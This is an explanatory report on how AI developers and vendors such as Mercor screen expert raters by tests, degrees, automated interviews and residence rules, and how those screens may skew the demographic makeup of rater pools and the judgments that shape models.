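# Credential screening and the demographic profile of expert rater pools

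## How raters' judgments enter a model, and why raters are screened

Companies that develop AI models pay people, called raters, to write, compare, grade and correct model answers. A rater pool is everyone whose judgments go into one model, project or supplier's data. Since about 2024, developers have increasingly sought expert raters, who are chosen for a degree, licence or professional experience, such as physicians for medical questions and lawyers for legal ones. Credential screening is the selection of raters by degree, licence, employment record or test result. It helps determine which languages, countries, disciplines and social classes are represented among the people whose judgments of what makes a good answer shape a model.

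A model gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict the text in very large collections. After this stage, it can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. Raters contribute to post-training, the further training that shapes how the model answers and acts.

### One medical question, step by step

Alice Chiao, a physician who once taught emergency medicine at Stanford, is a paid rater who asks models the kind of question a parent might ask, such as whether a child with a cough and a fever should see a doctor. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, describes how Chiao draws these questions from decades of practice. Choosing a question is itself a judgment that this worry, in these words and this language, is worth training on.

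The simplest way to use a physician is to have her write an example answer, which the model then learns to imitate. She decides what the answer includes, how long it is and how firm it sounds. If a parent asks about a child's fever, for example, she chooses whether to start with the warning signs or with the reassurance that most fevers pass.

Writing is slow, so developers also collect preference comparisons, in which the model produces two or more replies to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. Contrary Research, which publishes company analyses for investors, gives the example of board-certified physicians who rank competing diagnoses by their reasoning, their attention to alternative explanations and how they are communicated to the patient. The last criterion is much more subjective than the other two.

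No developer can have a physician read every reply a model produces in training. Instead it trains a reward model, a second model that learns from the comparisons to predict which answer raters would favour. In the standard form the reward model gives each reply a score *r*, and the scores imply a probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

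Training adjusts the reward model's scores until the probabilities they imply fit the raters' recorded choices as well as possible. Suppose seven physicians in ten prefer the reply that advises waiting a day and watching the child. The best-fitting scores then differ by ln(7/3), about 0.85, in that reply's favour. If only four in ten prefer it in another pool, the difference is ln(4/6), about −0.41, and the other reply scores higher. In each pool, the minority's view only narrows the gap between the two scores. The main model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely.

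A rubric makes the grounds of a judgment explicit in a written list of criteria for grading an answer, often with points. For the feverish child, a physician might give 5 points for naming the signs that call for urgent care, 4 for not suggesting aspirin (which is dangerous for children with some viral infections) and 3 for asking the child's age. A reply that does everything except ask the age earns 9 of 12 points, or 0.75. If a colleague adds 4 points for not frightening the parent, and the reply is frightening, its score falls to 9 of 16, or 0.56. Judgment enters through the choice of criteria, their weights and the grading. According to Gold, experts at Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies raters to AI developers, write their rubrics after consulting others in their field, and the resulting grades go back into training.

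Some tasks have answers that a program can check. If the question is the largest single dose of a fever medicine for a child of 14 kilograms, and the rule is 15 milligrams per kilogram, the program can check for an answer of 210 milligrams. A rater's judgment enters when someone chooses the question and the dosing rule, and it is no longer visible when the answer is marked. A person trained to dose by age band might have set a different answer. Contrary Research describes larger versions of this, in which experts help build simulated workplaces, such as a help desk with its tickets and customer histories, and automatic graders score how well the model resolves each case.

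Developers mix these methods, and not always in this order. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, cites work in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning behind a correct mathematical answer, which a check of the answer alone would miss. Softer judgments therefore remain useful even in fields with definite answers, despite the spread of checkable tasks.

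### Where models replace raters

AI feedback replaces human judgments with a model's, often based on written principles. It can be used in nearly any of the steps above. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used two OpenAI models to write rubrics for medical and scientific questions, avoiding the cost of human annotation. The models received a reference answer for each question and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The rubrics then served directly as the reward for training smaller models. With this method, no physician would write the criteria or grade the replies for the feverish child. Human judgment would enter through the reference answer, if a human wrote it.

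Commercial practice seems to be more mixed. In Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*, Alex Ratner, who runs the data company Snorkel AI, says that its experts devise the tasks and grading rubrics while AI does much of the laborious quality checking. He expects all useful training data to need both some human input and automated methods for the foreseeable future, though he has a commercial interest in that forecast because Snorkel sells this mixture. A preference comparison judges only one pair of replies, whereas a rubric can govern the grading of every reply the model writes to a question, and an automatic grader can apply it thousands of times without further input from its author. As AI feedback spreads, fewer people may make the human judgments, and each judgment may have more influence on the model. The spread of AI feedback also makes it harder to trace a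 finished model's habits to its raters.

### From developer to vendor to rater

Developers seldom recruit raters themselves. They hire vendors to recruit, test and pay them. Better-known vendors include Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing and Handshake. The developer specifies the raters it needs, such as physicians to grade advice to parents, and the vendor finds them, contracts with them and delivers their work.

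This arrangement keeps raters out of public view. They are independent contractors, so they are not counted among the developer's employees, and the vendor holds their résumés, interviews and tax forms. According to Contrary Research, Mercor contractors sign a confidentiality and intellectual-property agreement before starting. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* quotes a communications specialist under an assumed name because her contract has a confidentiality clause. Some details still become public. A Wall Street Journal article on Mercor's contractors, carried by Mint, names a lawyer who says one of her projects was for OpenAI. Snorkel's buyers are further removed from the raters because they pay for finished data products instead of hours of labour, so a developer could buy a dataset of medical rubrics without learning where the physicians trained.

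Much of the public evidence about raters therefore comes from job advertisements, investors' research and interviews with raters, all of which are slanted. Advertisements and investors' research tend to emphasise growth, and raters who talk to journalists may have more complaints than those who do not.

### From crowdworkers to experts

Earlier data work relied heavily on general crowdworkers, who did short tasks on platforms that required little or no specialised background. Contrary Research names Appen as a supplier of this commodity labelling, and Ratner told Reuters that developers have since moved past simple labelling to harder, higher-stakes data. Even on Prolific, a general British data-work site, experts now make up 30% of participants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

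Pay has split accordingly. The $400 in that headline is an advertised rate for a civil rights attorney; the same article gives $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report by Dagens PS on what physicians and lawyers earn from this work, gives more ordinary figures. Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for physicians and $60 to $150 for lawyers, and reports an overall average of $111. The average AI trainer earns about $31, according to figures Mercor compiled from job sites, and simple tasks pay $12 to $25. Actual pay can also be lower than advertised. Dagens PS cites a Finnish broadcaster's report on a company that offered €26 an hour or more for data labelling in Swedish, while workers on LinkedIn described earnings as low as €3.

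Gold cites an analyst at PitchBook, a financial data firm, who puts the market at a minimum of $17 billion. Contrary Research puts data labelling at $3.8 billion in 2024, not reaching $17.1 billion until 2030. The two estimates almost certainly measure different things, and company accounts are more reliable. Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). The company's chief executive, Brendan Foody, gave its latest monthly sales as $250 million, or $3 billion a year, in a post that NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) reproduces.

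That is gross revenue, and most of it passes through to the raters. Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile written for investors, estimates their share at 60 to 70%, which would be $150 million to $175 million in that month. At $111 an hour, this would pay for roughly 1.4 to 1.6 million hours, the equivalent of some 8,500 to 10,000 people working full time, or about the staff of a large hospital. Sacra counts more than 30,000 contractors active in a given week at Mercor, one of the main suppliers to the leading developers, so the typical contractor would work about 11 or 12 hours a week. These estimates of hours are rough because they treat all the revenue as coming from hourly work.

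### Why vendors screen

Vendors advertise credential screening as a way to make ratings more accurate. Almost anyone can say which of two summaries reads better, but a parent or a rater with no medical training cannot easily tell a sound reply about a child's breathing from a fluent and dangerous one. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, argues that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models grow more capable. Foody has a commercial interest in this claim, but raters' own experience gives it some support. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge AI, writes problems that he believes no model will solve for two years; Dagens PS reports that he has then watched ChatGPT answer in half an hour. A rater less skilled in the subject than such a model can correct little of its work.

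The argument for screening raters by credentials holds only for tasks that need specialist knowledge. Contrary Research notes that generalists without special credentials still write example answers for summarising, following instructions and conversation. Personal taste can also play a large part in those tasks.

Fraud is a more practical worry, since remote work at $100 an hour attracts impostors. Sacra, citing Forbes, mentions suspected North Korean contractors in Mercor's network and manipulated bonus payments. Mercor checks identity and background before anyone can log hours. These checks might catch a false name, but they would do little against the bonus fraud, which Forbes described as internal.

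A Mercor spokeswoman acknowledged to the Wall Street Journal that some contractors had used AI to critique the AI, according to Mint's version of the article. When this happens, the developer unknowingly pays expert rates for AI feedback. Entry tests screen out some unsuitable people in advance, and time-tracking software monitors those who pass.

Law and payment systems limit who can join the pool, however well a person would score on the vendor's tests. Contrary Research says Mercor's contractors file an American tax form that depends on where they live, then set up payment through Stripe, or through Wise where Stripe does not operate. Sanctions close some countries to American companies altogether.

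### Competence and outlook

Apart from the limits on payment, these reasons concern competence, meaning the ability and care to get an answer right where there is a right answer. A competent rater knows the right dose and knows that a child who struggles for breath needs help at once. Competent raters still differ in outlook, which includes how much risk they tolerate, what tone they find kind or condescending, how far they think a reply should defer to authority, and what they find funny.

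Medical knowledge and outlook are easy to confuse in a rater's judgments. Chiao told Gold that she steps in when a reply could mislead, could be alarmist, or is not quite safe. Judging whether a reply misleads about symptoms takes mostly medical knowledge, but judging whether it is alarmist also depends on outlook and on circumstances that a physician may overlook, such as whether a clinic is ten minutes away or a visit costs the family a week's wages.

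Mercor ran into the difference when it hired writers from the Harvard Lampoon, the university's humour publication, to make a model funnier. They produced jokes and rubrics for jokes. According to Gold, Foody concluded that humour varies by geography and that the company needed experts who understood what people find funny in different places.

Medical training shapes part of a physician's outlook, such as their attitude to risk, and a developer that wants physicians' judgment probably wants that attitude too. Other parts, which a medical licence does not certify, may still be common among physician raters, because the people who can afford the degree, hear of the vendor, interview in its working language and receive its payments may come disproportionately from certain countries and families.

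Screening raters for competence also changes the outlook of the pool if people with different outlooks pass the screen at different rates. That change can reach the model only through tasks where outlook can affect a rater's judgment. It could well alter the advice to wait a day and watch, but it would not change the 210-milligram figure.

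## What applicants must pass: tests, degrees and location rules

Whether people with different outlooks pass at different rates depends on what the screen tests. Published entry rules cover four main requirements: knowledge of a subject, command of a language, agreement with the client's own judgments, and place of residence. Vendors advertise the need for subject knowledge, but applicants who have it can still be excluded for failing any of the other three. The most precise descriptions come from two AI developers, OpenAI and Meta, and both date from before the shift to expert raters.

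### OpenAI's criteria for InstructGPT

ChatGPT developed from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. Many of InstructGPT's prompts came from outside users of OpenAI's service, and some touched on offensive or distressing subjects, so the company wanted raters who would notice such material and handle it well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI chose these raters from candidates found on Upwork, a freelancing site, or through Scale AI.

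Candidates first labelled prompts and answers as sensitive or not, and the researchers measured how often these labels agreed with the ones they had already assigned. Sensitive text was anything that could stir strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political content. Next, candidates ranked several model answers to a user's prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. Candidates then wrote replies to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers scored the replies from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

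The cutoffs were about 75% agreement on flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. The researchers treated these as soft limits and used their judgment to make the final choice from anonymised results.

A calibration question is a test item with an expected answer set in advance. It measures competence well when there is a right answer, but many of OpenAI's items probably had none. Suppose two replies to the parent of a feverish child are equally safe, but one is brisk and the other is soothing. If the researchers preferred the brisk reply, a candidate who chose the soothing one would lose a point. Candidates could disagree like this on a quarter of the items and still pass, so the test allowed for some difference in outlook, but not a large one.

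Ouyang and colleagues hoped to assemble a team that could together recognise sensitive speech about many cultural groups. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic criteria, so they asked candidates for which groups they could identify such speech. Candidates assessed themselves, however, which favours confident people over modest ones.

### Meta's four tests for Llama 2

A year later Meta published a stricter procedure for Llama 2, a family of models it released for download. Candidates took four tests (Touvron et al., 2023, *Llama 2*).

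| Test | What candidates did | Pass mark | What it mostly measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in all | 90% on the opening section, then an average of 4 on the other two | Language |
| Sensitive topics | 42 questions on sensitive topics and answer ranking, with two written answers | 80% agreement with Meta's criteria, and 4 out of 5 for the writing | Agreement with the client |
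| Quality criteria | 31 questions that involved grading and ranking answers | Agreement with the team on more than 26 | Agreement with the client |
| Written answers | Replies to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average above 4 | Writing, and adherence to Meta's standards |

Members of Meta's team first answered the questions in the test of quality criteria. A candidate then had to match the team's preferences on at least 27 of 31 questions, or 87%, well above OpenAI's soft limit. Some of those preferences were probably about style. When Meta later had people compare Llama 2 with ChatGPT on factual questions, it noticed cases in which both answers were correct and the raters chose Llama 2's for its style.

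The order of the tests also mattered, because anyone who scored below 90% on the opening section, which appears to have been the grammar section, could not continue, even if they would have judged answers well. Meta intended Llama 2 for use in English, so a high standard of English made sense for people who would write example answers, but it is harder to justify for people who would only compare them. Meta also employed content managers who reviewed the annotations and could correct small grammar and spelling mistakes before approving a text. A candidate with sound judgment but imperfect grammar could have contributed with some editing. The tests had wide influence because Llama 2's training used more than a million new human-annotated examples.

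Neither procedure required a degree or tested specialist knowledge, and a physician faced the same questions as a shop assistant.

Neither procedure is still in use, and later practice is less visible because so much recruitment has moved to vendors. Vendors may well still use agreement tests. According to Contrary Research, some Mercor roles require applicants to analyse prompts and model responses with a rubric before the video interview, an exercise that resembles Meta's 31 questions. Mercor can also score and weight the same assessment differently for different roles. It gives applicants no scores or detailed results, so an outsider cannot tell whether a failed applicant lacked knowledge or merely disagreed with the client.

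### Degrees and years of work

Most of what follows about vendors describes Mercor, which publishes detailed help pages for applicants. Even within Mercor, requirements differ greatly by discipline.

In December 2026 Mercor sought exploration geophysicists, at $80 to $90 an hour, to test models built by a mineral exploration client. Applicants need a degree in geophysics or a closely related field and hands-on experience of real exploration projects, "not only academic modeling", according to a copy of the notice on the job board AITraining.jobs, *Geophysics Expert*. Mercor prefers people who have worked for a mining company or an exploration team.

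Programmers need years of experience instead of a degree. Mercor's *Scala Expert* notice requires at least five years' professional or research experience in Scala or one of several other languages, including COBOL and Fortran, and the ability to explain technical reasoning clearly in writing. Mint's article describes a worker whose background matched the job less closely. Katie Williams, who studied video editing and had worked in news and social-media marketing, applied for what looked like a video editor's job at up to $45 an hour. She now captions clips and rates generated videos.

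Mercor also recruits generalists. For one such role, according to a notice in PitchMeAI's *Want to get hired at Mercor?*, it requires no formal education and looks instead for curiosity, clarity and reasoning. But applicants must complete a short unpaid work trial, which is easier for people who can afford to work for free.

Mercor's published checks verify degrees less thoroughly than these requirements suggest. Its page on identity checks describes the background check as covering employment and education history, but the page on the background check lists criminal records, regulatory and disciplinary databases, civil litigation and international watchlists, with no check of degrees. The disciplinary databases might expose a lawyer or financier who falsely claims a licence, but the evidence for a geophysicist's degree may consist of a résumé, perhaps a LinkedIn profile, and whatever the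 interview brings out. A résumé also affects which tests an applicant notices, since Mercor recommends up to two assessments at a time based on the applicant's profile, field and current openings.

Other vendors recruit from different populations. Handshake began as a recruiting site for students and now reaches 18 million students and alumni of more than 1,500 educational institutions. Contrary Research describes Handshake's selling point as its supply of educated, English-fluent workers. Recruiting from this network selects for education before any test, because most people in it have been to college. Turing uses automated vetting to sort a pool of more than 3 million software developers. Micro1 uses an AI called Zara to interview applicants.

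Bianet says everyone in this work enters through an AI-run video assessment, including raters engaged through Scale's site Outlier and Surge's site DataAnnotation. That claim is probably too sweeping, since Contrary Research notes that Surge, with a network of about a million annotators, lacks an AI recruiting platform like Mercor's.

### What the automated interview scores

Mercor's interview lasts about 20 minutes. According to Mercor's account of its data practices, the AI interviewer generates questions from the applicant's résumé and the job description, then transcribes and evaluates the answers. The company uses the interview, the résumé and public profiles, such as a programmer's GitHub page, to judge candidates' fit for a role. According to Contrary Research, the interviewer assesses technical depth, reasoning, clarity of communication and expertise in the field. Mercor told the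 Wall Street Journal that a small percentage of applicants must also share their screens to show their work.

The interview tests language along with knowledge. Mercor conducts it in English unless a notice specifies otherwise, advises applicants to speak clearly and briefly, and warns that the AI may interrupt after a long silence. A cardiologist who pauses to find an English word could lose track of an answer she would have given easily in Portuguese. Captions are on by default, and applicants can ask the AI to repeat a question or tell it that they had not finished. They can take unlimited practice interviews and retake the real one up to three times. But Mercor asks them in the waiting room to save retakes for technical problems, and hiring managers can see how many they have used.

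Bianet reports that the interviewers note "ums", "likes" and words per minute, and use cadence, enunciation and pacing to infer how logically a candidate thinks. It gives no source, and Mercor's own pages don't mention these measures. Applicants cannot easily check the claim because Mercor does not share recordings or transcripts with them.

Non-native speech could still affect the result without being scored directly. If the software mistranscribes the name of a drug, the evaluator grades an answer the applicant never gave. Judging "clarity of communication" may also reward fluent speech over careful thought. On the other hand, a model that uses only a transcript has no access to the applicant's accent, so it may be fairer than a human interviewer. Which effect is larger depends on details that Mercor has not published, including how much the evaluation relies on the recording as well as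 the transcript. An earlier version of Mercor's *Privacy Policy* allowed it to send recordings and transcripts to outside language-model companies for evaluation, so the evaluator may not have been Mercor's own system.

The interview requires English, a computer with a microphone and camera, a stable internet connection and a quiet room. The site does not work in mobile browsers. These requirements are harder to meet for a junior doctor who shares a flat and goes online mainly by phone than for a consultant with a home office.

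Some people cannot do a spoken interview. In September 2025, Mercor's help site invited applicants to request non-verbal interviews and alternative assessments. By October 2026, its interview page called the AI interview the "standard and only method for screening candidates" and ruled out chat as a substitute. That claim does not fit well with Mercor's written tests and work trials. The company may still make exceptions, but the page gives deaf applicants little reason to expect one.

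### Experiments on automated interviews

The largest experiment studied applicants for customer-service jobs, not rater jobs. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in all three groups, using the interview and a standardised test. The 48 job postings were for entry-level work in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

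AI-led interviews raised job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and retention after 30 days by 17%, although professional recruiters had forecast that the AI would do worse. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. They attribute the gain to consistency, because the AI followed a more regular structure than human interviewers while still responding to each applicant, and its interviews tended to yield more information relevant to hiring. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI, although applicants found it less natural to talk to and about 7% of its interviews had technical glitches.

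This is good evidence that an AI can conduct a useful interview. It is weaker evidence that an AI can also mark one, because humans judged every applicant in the experiment, whereas Mercor's system evaluates performance itself, and a human may or may not review the result. The jobs also differ, since spoken fluency matters much more for a customer-service agent, who often talks for a living, than for a geophysicist hired to type comments on survey data.

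An interview can also change a pool before anyone marks it, because some applicants never complete it. In *Better Together* (2025), researchers randomly assigned applicants for a single job to a conventional hiring process or to one with an AI interview. Only 25% of the 25,536 people invited to the AI interview completed it. The other 19,133 formally remained candidates, but in practice recruiters concentrated on those who had completed and passed the interview. If Mercor's applicants behave at all similarly, more people are lost by not completing the interview than many tests would remove. The completion rate alone does not show who drops out. They could be people with better offers, people without a quiet room, or people who doubt their English, and each possibility would leave a different pool.

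Neither experiment varied the applicants' accents, so neither shows whether an automated interviewer penalises non-native speech. A direct test would compare the scores of actors who give identical answers in different accents. No such audit of a rater vendor's interview seems to be public.

### Identity and background checks

Successful applicants must then prove their identity. Mercor verifies a mobile number and rejects internet-based numbers. It also requires a government identity document and a short selfie video, submitted through Persona, an outside verification company. Mercor usually repeats this check with each new offer. The phone must run at least Android 9 or iOS 17.6, which many ordinary phones do.

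The background check takes longer, typically five to seven business days. Applicants list every address from the past seven years, and Mercor's screening companies base criminal-record checks on the countries in that list. A researcher who has lived in India, Canada and Norway during that time may need documents from all three, and Mercor does not reimburse their cost. A cleared check normally remains valid for five years.

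Like Mercor, iMerit runs background checks. According to its *Background Check* page, they are compulsory for the experts it calls Scholars, and anyone who declines loses access to its work platforms.

Applicants must also trust the vendor with their personal data. At least seven class-action suits followed a data breach that allegedly exposed Mercor contractors' recorded interviews and facial data, according to a Wall Street Journal extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*. One suit alleges that Mercor unlawfully shared vetting data with partners. People who have a professional reputation to protect, or reason to fear their government, may now hesitate to hand over a passport and a recording of their face.

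### Where applicants may live

Residence rules exclude people regardless of what they know. In November 2026 Mercor listed 86 locations whose residents could not register, receive an offer or start a contract. The list includes countries under heavy American sanctions, such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba, but also China, Pakistan, Ethiopia, Kenya and Ukraine. China and Pakistan together have about a fifth of the world's people. English is an official language in several listed countries, including Kenya, Pakistan, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe, so many graduates there could presumably manage the interview.

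Mercor attributes the list to operational and payment-processing limitations, but payment does not obviously explain every exclusion. In January 2026 Mercor's list of payable countries still included Kenya, Pakistan, Hong Kong, Georgia, Armenia and six other places that had joined the excluded list by November. Stripe, Mercor's main payment processor, may have withdrawn from some of them, or Mercor may have had other reasons, such as fraud or clients' wishes. Whatever the cause, a change in business rules closed the pool to Kenyan residents within a year, regardless of their expertise.

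Individual notices can be narrower still. The geophysics notice excludes residents of Niger and Togo, which are not on Mercor's general list. It also excludes residents of Zambia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Guinea and Kazakhstan, all important mining countries. The rule is based on residence, so a geologist living in Lusaka cannot apply, even with experience in Zambian copper. Elsewhere on the same job board, Sovrano AI offers $40 to $125 an hour to people in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Canada or Australia who have a background in physics. Physics does not vary by country, so that location rule must serve some other purpose, perhaps related to language, law or a client's preference.

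Because these rules concern residence, they separate people of the same nationality. A Kenyan physician in Berlin can join Mercor if she has the right to freelance in Germany, as Mercor requires in the European Union, but her brother in Nairobi cannot. Immigration law also filters applicants by nationality. In Britain, according to Mercor, people on a Skilled Worker visa typically may not freelance outside their sponsoring employer, so a Nigerian doctor on that visa would usually have to decline work that a British colleague could accept. Under Mercor's *Work Authorization and Tax Guidance for US-Based Talent*, international students on F-1 visas can likewise join only under specific conditions.

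A residence rule can also help make raters representative of a model's users. One Mercor notice, *Language Model Expert Remote*, offers $36 an hour to people who judge how well models answer users' queries, and restricts the work to South Korea and the United States. If the client wants answers that suit users in South Korea, it makes sense to recruit raters who live there.

Mercor's *Bilingual Assessment Specialist* notice seeks people who can reliably write culturally accurate Simplified Chinese specific to China, but Mercor doesn't accept applicants who live in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao. Many of the raters will therefore be emigrants or students abroad, whose Chinese may be flawless but whose knowledge of daily life in China may be some years out of date. The notice also requires familiarity with ChatGPT or similar tools, which further favors people who live abroad. Applicants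 take a 15-minute AI interview and a 45-minute test of writing and rubric design, although the notice says the whole application takes 20 to 30 minutes.

### Claimed acceptance rates

Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants worldwide, according to Bianet. A low rate helps the company sell its raters as an elite, and other published numbers make the claim hard to interpret. Mint reports that Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, which at that rate would require between 1.5 million and 3 million applicants in one year. By February 2025, Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants since its founding.

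Applications may have grown that quickly, since Mercor pays $250 for a successful referral and its notices are very common on LinkedIn. The company may also count applications instead of people. A chemist who applies for 20 projects and joins one is in the pool, but only 5% of her applications succeeded. If Mercor counts this way, the share of people accepted could be several times the advertised rate.

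A low acceptance rate is also weak evidence of high standards. Applicants can fail because a role closes before they submit, because they never take the interview, or because a client wants someone in Seoul. Bianet describes PhD holders on Reddit who had not won a contract and could see no pattern in who did. People who complain online are not a fair sample of applicants, but their confusion is understandable when a rejection can be based on knowledge, speech, taste or address, and the vendor does not tell them which.

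## Who is likely to pass: selection arithmetic and education statistics

Vendors publish their entry rules but seldom say how different groups fare under them. An outsider can still estimate the makeup of the pool a screen would produce, using each group's share of applicants and its pass rate. Official statistics on who holds degrees supply some of the numbers. Applicant shares are harder to find because people choose whether to apply.

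### The share formula

A group's share of the pool after screening is its share of the applicants times its pass rate, divided by the sum of the same products over all groups. For group A, with *s* for applicant share and *p* for pass rate:

share of A after screening = (s_A × p_A) / (s_A × p_A + s_B × p_B + …)

Suppose 1,000 native English speakers and 1,000 people who learned English later apply to a vendor, and 20% of the first group pass its screen, compared with 10% of the second. (These rates are invented.) The screen admits 200 and 100 people, so equal applicant shares become 67% and 33%. The vendor then adds a background check, which 90% of the remaining native speakers pass but only 60% of the others, perhaps because more of them need papers from several countries. That leaves 180 and 60 people, or 75% and 25%. The background check rejects a much smaller share of people than the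 first screen, but it still widens the gap because the ratios between the groups' pass rates multiply, and 2 to 1 times 1.5 to 1 gives 3 to 1.

The second set of pass rates has to describe people who already passed the first step. If the vendor tests English twice, the first test removes most people with weak English, so the groups' pass rates on the second test will differ little. If the second test measures exactly the same skill to the same standard, it removes nobody and the shares stay at 67% and 33%.

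A strict filter does not by itself change the demographic mix. If it passes 1% of every group, each group's share of the pool is the same as its share of applicants. A residence ban sets a group's pass rate to zero, so no one from that group enters the pool, however many apply.

### Why stricter cutoffs widen gaps

In this example, two groups' interview scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread, and their averages are half a standard deviation apart. (The standard deviation measures spread; about two-thirds of a group score within one standard deviation of its average.) The scores overlap so much that a randomly chosen person from the lower-scoring group outscores a randomly chosen person from the other group 36% of the time. The makeup of the pool depends on where the vendor sets the cutoff. The last column below assumes equal numbers of applicants from each group.

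| Pass rate, higher-scoring group | Pass rate, lower-scoring group | Ratio | Higher-scoring group's share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 1.1 | 53% |
| 50% | 31% | 1.6 | 62% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 1% | 0.24% | 4.2 | 81% |

The ratio grows as the cutoff rises because the groups are more imbalanced at higher scores. At the higher-scoring group's average, 1.1 of its members have that score for every member of the other group who does. The figure is 1.9 one standard deviation above that average, 3.1 at two and 5.1 at three. A strict cutoff excludes people with middle scores, where the groups are nearly balanced, and keeps only those with top scores, where the imbalance is largest.

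If Mercor accepted its advertised 1% to 2% of applicants on test scores alone, even a modest gap in average scores between two groups would give the higher-scoring group most of the places. But Mercor rejects many applicants for reasons unrelated to their scores, so the effective cutoff may be much less strict.

The result also depends on the assumption that both groups' scores are equally spread. Suppose the lower-scoring group's scores vary 20% more, which is plausible for applicants who learned English late, since some studied abroad for years and others never left home. At a cutoff that passes 10% of the higher-scoring group, that group's pass rate is then 1.5 times the other group's. At a cutoff that passes 1%, it is only 1.1 times as high, so stricter selection narrows the gap. No vendor appears to have published score distributions by group, so whether stricter selection widens or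 narrows the gap on real rater tests is a guess, although equal spread is the usual starting assumption.

### What an agreement test does to small differences

Meta's test for Llama 2 raters, which required at least 27 matches with the team's own answers on 31 questions, can produce larger gaps than any in the table. If a candidate agrees with the researchers on a fraction *q* of such questions, and each question is independent of the rest, the chance of passing is the sum of the binomial probabilities of 27, 28, 29, 30 and 31 matches:

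P(pass) = Σ C(31, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(31 − k), for k from 27 to 31

Someone who agrees with the researchers 90% of the time has about an 81% chance of passing. The chance falls to 49% at 85% agreement, 23% at 80%, and about 8% at 75%, so a 15-percentage-point difference in agreement produces an about tenfold difference in pass rates.

Differences in taste alone can produce a large gap in pass rates. In a hypothetical case, 21 of the 31 questions have a right answer and the other 10 are matters of taste. Two physicians each match the researchers 95% of the time on the questions with a right answer. On the questions of taste, one agrees with the researchers 80% of the time and the other 50%. The first physician has an 82% chance of passing, and the second has a 20% chance. If the first physician's tastes are common in one country and the second's in another, and the two countries send equal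 numbers of equally skilled applicants, about four in five of those who pass will come from the first country.

The split between knowledge and taste questions is made up for illustration, and a test with fewer taste questions would select less strongly for taste. Adding questions makes a test statistically more reliable, so it separates people more sharply by both knowledge and taste. This also makes the test better at selecting people who think like the people who wrote it.

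### The adverse impact ratio and American law

Employment lawyers' standard measure of such gaps is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's pass rate divided by the highest group's pass rate. In the first invented example, it is 10% divided by 20%, or 0.5. Under the four-fifths rule, American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. With the two bell curves, the ratio is 0.87 when the cutoff passes 90% of the higher-scoring group, which satisfies the rule, but it falls to 0.62 when the cutoff passes only half of that group. Agreement rates of 90% and 75% on Meta's test would give a ratio of 0.10.

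A vendor with several filters could meet the standard at each one and still miss it overall. For example, four filters with a ratio of 0.85 each have a combined ratio of 0.52.

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which several federal agencies adopted in 1978. If the ratio is low, the employer must show that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A vendor could probably show this more easily for a medical licence than for a timed grammar test. The guidelines rest on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established liability for disparate impact (the harm a neutral rule does to a protected group), was about credential screening. As Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* recounts, the Supreme Court ruled that the company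 could not require a certain level of education, or a pass on an internal test, for its best-paid departments, because the requirement fell more heavily on racial minorities.

Raters would struggle to use this precedent. Title VII covers private employers with fifteen or more workers, according to National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025), but American courts generally hold that it protects employees and applicants for employment, not independent contractors. Courts consider how much the company controls the work, whatever the contract calls the worker. A rater whose vendor tracks her time and dictates her methods might therefore persuade a judge that she is an employee, though being free to choose her own hours would weaken her case. An older federal law, Section 1981, does cover contractors, chiefly against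 racial discrimination, but only when the discrimination is intentional.

Even for employees, the traits that Title VII protects correspond poorly to those that distinguish rater pools. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) lists the protected traits as race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The list omits social class and academic discipline, and citizenship as such does not count as national origin. Title VII also exempts the employment of non-citizens outside the United States, so a Brazilian doctor in Recife who fails an interview because of her English has no claim under it.

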